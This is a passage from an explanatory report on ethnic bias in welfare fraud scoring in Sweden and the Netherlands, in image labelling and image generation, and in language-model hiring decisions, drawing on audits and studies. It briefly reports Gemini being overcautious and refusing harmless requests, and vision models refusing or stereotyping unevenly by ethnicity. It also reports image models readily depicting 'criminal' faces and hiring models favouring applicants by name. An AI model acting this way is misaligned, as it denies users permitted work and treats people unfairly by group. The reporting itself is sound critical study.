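The agency's own 2018 report also weakens the argument about human decisions. From late 2016, if a check found an error, the agency sent high-risk parents whose past claims had reached a certain level to the fraud investigators. It only monitored the future claims of other parents. Försäkringskassan acknowledged that caseworkers no longer judged whether an error might be deliberate before sending a case to the investigators. A person still decided the outcome of an investigation, but two parents who made the same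 error could be treated differently because of their scores.

Few of these suspicions ended in a conviction. The agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit in 2022 and referred 1,686 to the police. In 2023, prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Intent is hard to prove, so some of the people who weren't convicted may still have committed fraud.

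Försäkringskassan had also designed a fairness test. The agency would not explain why the test was necessary if an investigation is no disadvantage. The test first compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group passes unless its share doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points. If it fails, the agency compares the group's share of those selected with its share of those correctly selected, and allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. If the group fails both comparisons, the matter goes to the legal department, which can still approve the model.

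These limits allow large disparities. Suppose that people with a foreign background are 25% of applicants. If the model selected them 2.5 times as often as everyone else, they would make up about 45% of those selected, which passes because it is less than double their share of applicants. The model would fail only if it selected them at least three times as often. When Lighthouse Reports ran the test on the 2017 data, the model failed the first comparison only for people with higher education, because it had selected so few of them. It passed the second comparison for every group.

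The agency refused to publish its own results from the test or say how often it had used the test, saying that disclosure would help people cheat. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a model's inputs and weights secret, but a much weaker one for withholding results by country of birth, since applicants can't change where they were born to avoid a check.

### How the Swedish model came to an end

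Officials had raised doubts about the system for years. In 2020, the agency's data protection officer questioned whether it was legal. After the reporters published their findings in November 2024, Amnesty International called on the agency to stop using the system. But the agency was still using risk profiles in May 2025, when it described them to the government as an effective tool against benefit crime (Försäkringskassan, 2025).

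In June 2025, Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse Reports article as one of the reasons. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the machine-learning profile for this benefit just over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY's decision of 18 November, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), closed the case because the processing IMY had meant to examine was over, and did not rule on whether the model had been lawful.

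The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's new AI regulation. It saw no need to bring the model back because employers now send it data on absences, which it expects to be fairly accurate. The agency can use this data as grounds for checking a particular person. If the data is as accurate as the agency expects, a return to the old score would also be harder to justify.

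### The Dutch student grant checks

In the Netherlands, a much simpler score produced a similar pattern. Students could receive a grant for living away from their parents, and some claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, the education agency DUO gave recipients a risk score from 0 to 180 to help it decide whose address to check. The score used fixed rules and only three criteria, with higher scores for students who were younger, in vocational education or living near their parents. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk.

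None of the criteria mentions origin. But suppose Hodan's 18-year-old brother is training as a mechanic and rents a room from an aunt who lives 800 metres from their parents. He would probably get a high score even if he really lived with her.

DUO asked the national statistics office to match its records with data on students' origins. The office supplied only group figures, rounded to the nearest ten, so nobody at DUO could see an individual's background. *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by Algorithm Audit, an organisation that tests public algorithms for bias, analyses these figures. It focuses on 248,650 students who received the grant in 2014, the last year it was open to both university and vocational students. The analysis counts students as having a "non-European migration background" if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe. Sweden's definition of family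 origin is narrower because it requires both parents to be foreign-born.

Compared with students of Dutch origin, students with a non-European background were:

- 2.0 times as likely to receive a high-risk score
- 6.2 times as likely to be picked by an official for a home visit
- 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found no misuse

The score contributed to the gap mainly through education level and distance from parents. Students with a non-European background were more often in the lowest levels of vocational education and lived close to their parents more often. Age probably reduced the gap somewhat, because the rules gave younger students more points and recipients over 22 were more likely to have a non-European background.

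Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on origin. Their program repeatedly splits students into groups by the three criteria, looking for groups that the score treats differently. They left out students whose risk was unknown, for instance because DUO didn't know the distance to their parents. The program divided the other 214,599 into three groups, and the researchers then used the official statistics to estimate how many students in each had a non-European background:

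| Typical members | Students | High risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students, closer to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The method could help auditors in countries such as France, where ethnic data are scarce. But the program can only point to vocational students who live near their parents, so someone still has to know or find out which ethnic groups those students tend to belong to.

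### The part played by officials

Most of the gap in home visits arose after the computer had assigned risk scores. A DUO official went through each region's list in order of score and picked students by hand, following written instructions. Students with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be picked as those of Dutch origin among students with a high-risk score, and 1.8 times as likely among those with a low-risk score.

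Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials' prejudice caused the gap, but its study did not set out to explain how the gap arose. There are some possible explanations in the instructions. Officials did not visit student houses, which would protect students of Dutch origin more if they are more likely to live in one. Officials also considered whether a student was registered with relatives, how many people lived at the address relative to its size, and how far it was from the parents' home. Distance therefore counted against students twice, in the score and in the officials' selection. Hodan's brother would attract attention both times, and also for living with his aunt.

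This is further evidence against the Swedish agency's argument that human decisions make a biased selection harmless. In the American health programme, doctors corrected little of the algorithm's bias, and at DUO human review widened the gap. People can only correct a score if they have better information than the program, and the reviewers at DUO partly relied on the same information.

Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely to be picked but only 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found nothing. If nearly everyone picked had a visit, a visit to someone in this group was about half as likely to find nothing. As in Sweden, investigations found misuse more often in this group, but more innocent people in it were also investigated.

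Unlike in Sweden, the random sample was too small to show whether the group really misused the grant more often. According to Holstege and colleagues, DUO had actual outcomes for only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the 2014 and 2019 data. Algorithm Audit concludes that the many findings of misuse in the non-European group largely result from excessive checking. Excessive checking plausibly explains the number of findings, but it alone would not produce a higher hit rate. The higher rate could reflect a real difference, a better choice of whom to visit, or stricter judgements during the visits, and the data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

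Students with a non-European background also made up 79–85% of those who formally objected to a finding of misuse in the four years studied. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin. This suggests that its findings were no less reliable for minority students, at least among those who objected. But many more minority students still had to prove their innocence.

DUO scored more than 350,000 students with the profile before it stopped using it. Holstege and colleagues point out that the profile lacked justification. In 2024, the education minister apologised on behalf of the government for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. The chair of the Dutch data protection authority has warned that similar rule-based systems are "around every corner" in Dutch government agencies.

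### Whether agencies check their own decisions

Few agencies have published comparable figures. In February 2024, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions analysed the fairness of a machine-learning system that vets payments of Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for people of working age. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information rules. Computer Weekly reports that the department found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it analysed, including nationality. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the nationality gap, but the gap could be large or small and could disadvantage either British or foreign claimants. As in France, a comparison by nationality would also miss citizens from ethnic minorities.

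Sweden's National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen) examined seven agencies in 2026, including the Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan), the police and the tax agency. It found that they seldom look for ethnic discrimination in their decisions unless someone complains. Some had compared outcomes for people born in Sweden and abroad, but only the police had done so to look for discrimination. A claimant rarely has enough information to complain, because a single refusal or investigation looks much the same whether or not it is part of a pattern.

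The audit found that caseworkers at Försäkringskassan tended to assume that people with foreign names didn't speak Swedish, and wrote to them instead of phoning, which could make their cases take longer. This habit had nothing to do with a risk score, so an agency that tested only its algorithms would miss it.

Several agencies told the auditors they were unsure whether privacy law allowed ethnic comparisons. Riksrevisionen replied that country of birth does not always count as sensitive data, and that agencies could group countries by region, which would be more useful than simply dividing people into native-born and foreign-born. The figures for Dutch students show that an agency can also make the comparison without learning anyone's origin, if a statistics office does the matching. The Swedish government agreed that discrimination could go undetected, and has instructed the equality ombudsman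 to help agencies look for it.

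## Incidents and audits of image labelling and image generation

Most of what is known about the output of photo apps and image generators comes from users who publish bad results and from researchers who run many pictures or requests through a system. A screenshot shows that a system produced an output at least once. Finding out how often this happens, and to whom, requires an audit, in which somebody tests a known set of pictures or requests and counts the results.

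### How a system picks a label

A basic labelling program scores each word on a fixed list for how well it fits a picture, then displays the words that score above a threshold. Suppose Hodan uploads a photo of herself with a hairdryer, and the program gives "person" 0.62, "power tool" 0.41, "gun" 0.38 and "hairdryer" 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, the program displays only "person", but with a threshold of 0.35 it also displays "power tool" and "gun".

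An image-labelling program learns to score labels from pictures that already have them. Paid workers labelled the pictures in older collections by hand. Newer systems learn from hundreds of millions of web pictures and whatever text accompanied them. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Users write their own list of labels, and CLIP measures how closely a picture matches a sentence such as "a photo of a criminal".

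An ethnic stereotype can enter an image-labelling system through its labels, its training data or its confidence threshold. The list of labels may include an insult, and workers may attach it to pictures of one group. Captions taken from the web may mention crime more often beside some faces than others. If the training pictures include few Black people, the system will be worse at recognising them, and a low threshold allows it to apply labels even when its confidence is low.

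In the CLIP tests described below, researchers turned the matches into scores with this formula:

score of a label = e^(100 × its match) ÷ sum of e^(100 × match) over all labels

Suppose Hodan's portrait matches "criminal" at 0.22, "human being" at 0.20 and six other labels at 0.15 each. "Criminal" then scores 88% and "human being" 12%. A difference of 0.02 in the match becomes a difference of 76 percentage points in the score, and the scores add up to 100% even if every label is a poor fit.

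### Four incidents, 2015 to 2021

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. Within months, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), the Black software engineer Jacky Alciné reported that it kept labelling him and a friend "gorillas". Digital Trends reported that the app had applied the label to an entire collection of photos. Google apologised and promised to work on its word list and its recognition of dark-skinned faces. Two former employees later blamed a shortage of Black people in the training pictures, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database.

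Google's lasting fix was to block words from the app's tags and searches. It confirmed to Wired, in an article also held in the AI Incident Database, that it had blocked "gorilla" and later "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". In 2023 the app still couldn't find photos of gorillas. Blocking a word reliably prevents the offensive label, but users then can't tell whether the underlying recognition has improved.

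In 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford built a website called ImageNet Roulette to expose the labels in ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million pictures that researchers had long used to train image software. Visitors uploaded a photo and received one of ImageNet's labels for people. The labels came from a dictionary database and included racial slurs, and online workers had matched them to pictures. The site labelled one young Black man an "offender" and a "wrongdoer". The fault lay in the list of labels, because a portrait can't show that someone is a wrongdoer. ImageNet's team, which had already been reviewing the labels, judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories for people unsafe and removed about 600,000 pictures.

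The third incident concerned Google Vision Cloud, a service that labels images for other companies' software. In *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, Kayser-Bril describes an April 2020 test of the service by AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems. The service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person with a hand-held thermometer "gun", and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". In a second test, laying a salmon-coloured tint over a dark-skinned hand in one picture changed the label from "gun" to "monocular".

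The tint test is better evidence than the first comparison because everything else in the picture stayed the same. But it used only one picture, and the label "monocular" is also wrong. Google apologised and adjusted the confidence scores for firearms. It said it had found such errors across a range of skin tones and no evidence of systemic bias. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher who tried several other images, thought this might be an inaccuracy without a statistical bias. Kayser-Bril suspects that dark-skinned people appeared more often in violent scenes in the training pictures, which is plausible but unproven. A false "gun" label could cause harm beyond offence, because American schools and concert halls use weapon-recognition software.

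In 2021 Facebook asked people who had watched a British newspaper's video of Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos "about Primates". The company apologised and switched off the feature. A Newsweek opinion piece mentions this apology and Google's, and complains that large technology companies usually respond to such accusations by committing further to the same technology.

These incidents exposed faults, and three of them led companies to change their products. But nobody reported how often the same systems mislabelled white people, so the incidents don't show how large any difference between groups was.

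### What the CLIP audits measured

OpenAI measured such differences before other companies had built much on CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the model, includes a test that *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) describes in more detail. The researchers gave CLIP 10,000 photos of faces and a list of 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined a race and a sex, three concerned crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"), and four were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan".

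| Group in the photo | Crime-related label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The non-human labels fit the pattern of the Google Photos incident, but the crime labels don't fit the usual stereotype, since White faces received them most often. The test's design may partly explain this, because a face got a crime label only when none of the 14 race labels matched better. Web captions seldom mention that a white person is white, so "white man" may have matched some white men's faces less well than "criminal" did. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) summarises earlier work by Wolfe and Caliskan that supports this explanation. They found that CLIP tends to match white faces with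 the plain word "person" and other faces with words for their race.

Agarwal and colleagues showed how much the list of labels affects the results. When they gave the same model a more suitable option by adding the label "child", the share of people aged 10 to 19 who received a crime-related or non-human label fell from 29.5% to 14.7%.

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of adding training data by comparing models of the same design trained on two web collections, LAION-400M, with 400 million captioned pictures, and LAION-2B, with about 2 billion. The test photos showed 597 people who had stated their own race, all with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. The models chose from a list with the same seven offensive labels as OpenAI's but only one harmless label, "human being".

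The table gives the percentage of men whose top label was "criminal", first with the smaller and then with the larger training collection.

| Men | Small model (B-16) | Small model (B-32) | Large model (L-14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89 → 49 | 99 → 80 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino | 84 → 38 | 98 → 51 | 2 → 71 |
| White | 63 → 27 | 89 → 33 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian | 42 → 10 | 89 → 10 | 0 → 29 |

In the large model, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 12% to 77%, the study's best-known result. But "suspicious person" fell by about as much as "criminal" rose for Black, Latino and White men, so the total share of these men given a label that implies wrongdoing changed little. That total rose most for White women, by about 55 percentage points, because the model labelled far fewer of them "human being".

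Every model in the table labelled Black men "criminal" more often than White men, and Black women more often than White women, whichever dataset it was trained on. Training on more data didn't reliably narrow the gap. In the B-32 model, for example, it lowered the rates for all men, but the difference between Black and White men grew from 10 percentage points to 46.

It is unclear whether size itself caused the changes. An earlier paper on the same models, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), classified 0.34% of captions in a sample of the larger collection as hateful, compared with 0.30% in the smaller one. The makers of the larger collection had also relaxed the filter that checks whether a caption fits its picture, so quality and size changed together. A developer could easily have missed the problem, because the large model's accuracy on a standard object-recognition test rose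 from 73.9% to 75.4% with the larger collection, while the share of faces it labelled "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4%.

*DataComp* (2023), a project to build better training datasets, ran a similar test on its own models. The models gave non-human labels to at most 0.1% of the faces in any group, but one still gave crime-related labels to a significant portion of people, and a second was often worse.

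### Stereotypes in web captions

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, looked for the source of such associations in the smaller collection itself. Their software detected about 200 million people in the pictures and estimated each person's apparent ethnicity where it could. They searched the captions for 63 words related to crime and compared each ethnic group's share of the matching pictures with its share of the whole collection.

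Middle Eastern people's share was about three times the expected level (206% higher), and Black people's was 51% higher than expected. The shares of White and East Asian people were each 22% lower. Middle Eastern people also had the most negative captions overall. A model trained to match pictures with these captions could learn to associate Middle Eastern faces with crime, even if no individual caption is false or hateful.

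There are good reasons to treat these findings with caution, however. A crime word in a caption may describe a victim, a police officer or an actor. The ethnic categories are also uncertain, because the two people who checked the software's work agreed with each other only slightly more often than with the software. Most importantly, the researchers could not show that the ethnic associations passed from captions to models, because too few of the captions containing the relevant words belonged to pictures of non-white people. For gender, simple counts of which words accompanied men and women predicted 60–70% of the variation in the models' bias.

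*What does CLIP know about a red circle?* (2023) reports that drawing a red circle around a person in a picture made CLIP more likely to match the picture with "missing person" or "suspected murderer". The paper suggests that the web images used to train CLIP included police footage and missing-person notices with people marked in this way. CLIP may therefore have learned to associate the circle with such labels.

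Larger training datasets may also teach models subtler prejudices. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the snap judgements people make about character from faces. They found that the more data CLIP models were trained on, the more closely the structure of their biases resembled the structure of human biases.

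### Current models that answer questions about photos

Most people now encounter image recognition through vision-language models, language models that also accept pictures. These models write an answer instead of choosing from a short list, and they can refuse to answer, so an auditor has to decide what to ask and how to count refusals.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models. They started with 48 photographs of people in six occupations, including chief executives, nurses and cooks. They used image software to make ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five ethnic groups and two sexes. They edited only the face, so the clothes, pose and background stayed the same.

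In one task, the models compared two versions of the same photograph and had to choose who appeared to earn more. They often favoured white men and chose Black women least. When comparing two groups, GPT-5 and Gemini each picked one group over the other more than 90% of the time on average. When asked whom the user would feel more comfortable approaching, both had an average split closer to 70–30, and the ranking of ethnic groups varied between models. These averages include comparisons between men and women, so they don't measure ethnic bias alone.

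To answer the income question, a model has to guess largely from group averages, because the picture contains little other relevant information. A model might choose the white man because white men earn more on average in the United States, which economists would call statistical discrimination. In another task, closer to a real decision, each model recommended a salary based on a job title, a short biography and a portrait. Changing only the face could change the amount. Some models recommended much less for non-white chief executives, but in other occupations the ethnic gaps shrank or reversed. A company could not predict from the income question alone how a model would treat its applicants.

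The researchers asked each paired question twice, changing the order of the pictures, and discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer. The results therefore describe only the choices models made when they answered. Refusal rates can also differ by ethnic group. *VISTA* (2026), an audit of six open models, found that Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of demographic questions about Asian people but 35.4% of those about Black people. Four of the models refused almost no questions, and one, LLaVA-NeXT, sometimes inferred personality from a person's apparent ethnicity.

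Bias is sometimes worse for attributes other than ethnicity. In *Bias in the Picture*, Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza (2025) tested vision-language models with 1,343 questions about news photographs and found the risk of biased answers particularly high for gender and occupation. Models that described the pictures more faithfully were not necessarily less biased.

The newer audits suggest that the problem has moved from insulting labels toward assumptions about income, status and character. None of them repeated OpenAI's 2021 test on the same faces, so they can't show whether the problem has shrunk overall.

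### Image generators and the default person

An image generator reverses the second step of imputation, in which the prejudiced clerk infers dishonesty from ethnicity. When a user asks for "a thief", the generator starts with the trait and has to produce a face. Even when the request is for "a person", it has to choose an appearance that the user never mentioned.

Bianchi and colleagues (2023) carried out one of the first large tests. According to *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026), they made 100 images for each of ten requests. According to Balestrio's summary, requests that named only an occupation or a trait produced images that amplified existing racial and gender disparities. Explicitly asking for the opposite of the stereotype had limited effect, so users may not be able to correct a stereotype by rewording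 their request.

Other researchers tested prompts that named nationalities and ethnicities. Balestrio describes a study by Ghosh and Caliskan in which the image generator Stable Diffusion produced images of "a person" that most resembled a light-skinned Western man, and sexualised women from some non-Western regions. Mucher and colleagues cite later work by Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, which compared prompts for people from many stigmatised groups. The ethnic terms produced the narrowest range of skin tones, so a generator can depict a minority when asked and still make its members look too much alike.

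In November 2023, during the war in Gaza, the Guardian reported that WhatsApp's sticker generator returned drawings of a boy with a gun for requests such as "Muslim boy Palestinian", and children playing or reading for "Israeli boy". Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said that it was addressing the problem and that such systems can return inaccurate or inappropriate results. Screenshots show that the stickers appeared and that they differed with the nationality in the request. However, the Guardian also found that results varied between users, and nobody published a count of how often the armed children appeared.

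### Gemini's overcorrection and current defaults

An overcorrection in Google's Gemini produced historically false pictures in February 2024. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 or America's founders received images that included Black and Asian people. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on a solution.

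The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted by TechCentral, argued instead that Gemini's makers intended exactly this output because of their ideology. He was right that Google meant Gemini to show varied people. But a general rule that ignored context better explains a soldier of the wrong ethnicity, especially as Google withdrew the feature so quickly. The episode is evidence against applying one demographic mix to every request, but it doesn't show that the original bias was imaginary.

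Two years later, Balestrio found the opposite default in Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Balestrio prompted each model 400 times with each of four phrases: "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone". Software classified 96.4% of the 3,200 faces as White. It classified none of Gemini's 1,600 faces as Black or Asian, and classified 38 of OpenAI's as Black and 6 as Asian. A set of 1,600 faces that matched the US population would include roughly 200 Black faces, so chance can't explain the result.

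The classifier may have overstated the uniformity. When Balestrio measured skin colour directly, Gemini's faces were darker and more varied than OpenAI's, although the classifier labelled both sets overwhelmingly White. The test used the companies' APIs, whereas the apps most people use may add their own instructions.

Mucher and colleagues compared generated images with US census figures, which avoided having to decide what a generic person should look like. They asked three generators for people with particular surnames, from particular places or in particular occupations, and made 100 images for each of 150 requests. Their benchmark for surnames was the same kind of census data used in BISG, the method banks' auditors use to estimate race. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented White people more than the other two generators did. Stable Diffusion 3.5 departed furthest from the census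 overall but produced the widest range of skin tones, so which generator looks worst depends on the measure. The researchers tested fast, cheap versions of the generators, and they don't claim that matching the census would make a generator fair.

Image models can also edit an existing face to fit a stereotype. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked a Gemini model and a GPT model to make artificial faces look Black, White, Asian or Hispanic, and also to make them look like people with or without a criminal record. The models complied with more than 97% of these requests, although no face can show a criminal record. A separate program then distinguished the "criminal" pictures from the others with 77% accuracy for Gemini and 86% for GPT, compared with 50% for guessing.

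The models therefore depicted criminals in a consistent way. The experiment doesn't show that this depiction relied on ethnic features, because every request also specified the person's ethnicity and the researchers did not test whether the "criminal" versions had, for example, darker skin. A separate experiment in the same study did show ethnic cues passing from edited pictures into text. In that experiment, models edited faces to suggest an ethnicity and a sexual orientation, with no mention of crime. When models then wrote character sketches from these pictures alone, they often chose surnames such as Chen and Tanaka for people edited to look Asian, and Torres and Ramirez for people edited to look Hispanic.

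## Experiments with matched job applications

A matched-application experiment isolates the effect of a single cue, like the tests that edited only the face in a photograph. Suppose Hodan applies for a job as a payroll clerk, and a researcher sends the same employer an application from "Emily Walsh" that is identical except for the name. If the employer invites only Emily, her name may be the reason, or the employer may have read the two applications in different moods. But if employers prefer Emily in many more pairs than they prefer Hodan, chance is no longer a good explanation.

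### The human baseline

Researchers ran these experiments on human employers long before they ran them on software. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, using names that Americans associate with White or Black people. Applicants with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, with a callback rate of roughly 9.7% compared with 6.5%. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) note in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* that, in the same experiment, a better résumé helped White applicants considerably but Black applicants hardly at all. Phelps's model of statistical discrimination predicts this if employers consider Black applicants' résumés less reliable and so give them less weight.

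Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the experiment in 2022 with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting gap at 2.1 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives it as 1.6 points after adjusting for differences between employers and occupations. Keita and colleagues also cite a review of more than 140 such experiments in 30 countries, which found that ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time.

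The experiment is much easier to run on language models. A recruiter who received both Hodan's and Emily's applications might notice that they were identical, but a model can assess each one in a separate request, without access to the other.

### The reversal across model generations

Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models on 6,006 American advertisements for entry-level jobs, from companies like those in the 2022 experiment. They created four pairs of applicants for each advertisement, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a first name and surname typical of White Americans and the other had a first name and surname typical of Black Americans. The researchers gave each model one applicant at a time, along with the company, job title, location and date of the advertisement, and asked for a "yes" or "no" on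 whether to offer a telephone interview.

A pair affects the gap only if the model accepts one applicant and rejects the other. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2023, accepted only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only the applicant with the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap is therefore:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If names had no effect, these 1,396 split pairs should divide about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even division. It takes the difference between the two counts, subtracts 1, squares the result and divides by the number of split pairs. For GPT-3.5 this gives 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

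The table lists all 14 models. A positive gap favours White-sounding names and a negative gap favours Black-sounding ones.

| Model | Applicants accepted | Only White-sounding name accepted | Only Black-sounding name accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 |
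| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 786 | 881 | −0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 193 | 354 | −0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 404 | 571 | −0.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |
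| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |

The 13 models that came out in 2024 or later all lean toward Black-sounding names. Chance could easily explain the gaps for four of them (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-oss, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3 Haiku). The gaps for Gemini and Grok are no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. The other seven gaps, which range from 0.61 to 3.01 points, remain significant.

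GPT-3.5 is the only model in the study from 2023, so the first half of this "reversal" depends on a single model. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training, the training that shapes a model's answers after it has learned from raw text, first pushed models past neutrality and then brought some of them back. The gender results support the idea of a common cause. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women. But nobody compared the same model before and after post-training, and the trend isn't smooth. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B four months apart, but their gaps are 3.01 and 0.16 points, so a model's size may matter as much as its release date.

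Most of these gaps are small. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule", which treats it as a warning sign if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Llama 3.1 accepted White-sounding names at about 93% of the rate for Black-sounding ones, and every other model was closer to equality. Employers in the 2004 experiment called back Black-sounding names at only 67% of the rate for White-sounding ones. GPT-3.5's gap in percentage points is close to that of the human employers in 2022, but the model accepted 91% of all applicants, rejecting about 10% of Black-sounding names and 8% of White-sounding ones.

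A model with a gap near zero may still react to names. GPT-oss gave different answers to the two applicants in 2,803 pairs, nearly 12% of the total, but the differences almost cancelled out. Some may come from reactions to particular names, and some from instability in the model's answers. Submitting the same application twice would have separated the two.

### A stricter test and its limits

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) investigated whether such results depend on how researchers ask the question. An earlier test involving charitable aid had found that models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. If that were generally true, an employer could get opposite biases from the same model by asking it to rank applicants rather than rate them individually.

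The two researchers gave five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients. They used 12 profiles for each of these three areas and combined each profile with 40 names. The models rated the profiles from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them in groups of four. For each of these three formats in each area, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and women with men, which made 36 comparisons in total.

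None of the 36 tests was significant after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The models rated job applications with Black names 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, about half the advantage in the charity test. In yes-or-no decisions, they shortlisted applications with Black names at a rate 0.2 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

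A result showing no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore calculated the test's detection limit, the smallest true difference it would detect 80% of the time. This is about 2.8 times the standard error, a measure of random variation in the result. For shortlisting, the standard error was 0.167 percentage points, so the limit was about 0.47 points. All seven clear gaps in the study by Gao and colleagues are larger than that.

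The new result doesn't quite contradict Gao and colleagues, because it is an average over five models. One of them, Qwen3.5-397B, was also in the earlier study, where it favoured Black-sounding names by 1.04 points. If it did so again and the other four showed no gap, the average would be only 0.21 points, well below the detection limit. With only 12 profiles, the new study may also have included few borderline cases, which are the only ones where a name can change a yes-or-no answer.

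As a further check, the researchers planted differences of known size in the emergency rankings and looked at whether their analysis recovered them:

| Planted difference (standard deviations) | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The test reliably found the two larger differences, but the intervals for the two smaller ones include zero. Most of the disputed biases are of that smaller size. To measure job rankings more precisely, Vohra and Ravikiran collected 12,000 more ranked positions, which let them rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 places in a ranking of four. The largest penalty in the charity test was 0.067 places, and they could not rule out one of that size in lending or emergency care.

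### List position and test recognition

The order of the list also affected rankings. The application at the top gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of ethnicity or gender. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that list position mattered about as much as ethnicity or gender, and possibly more. An employer who always lists applicants alphabetically could therefore give an advantage to some surnames even if ethnicity had no effect on the model's rankings.

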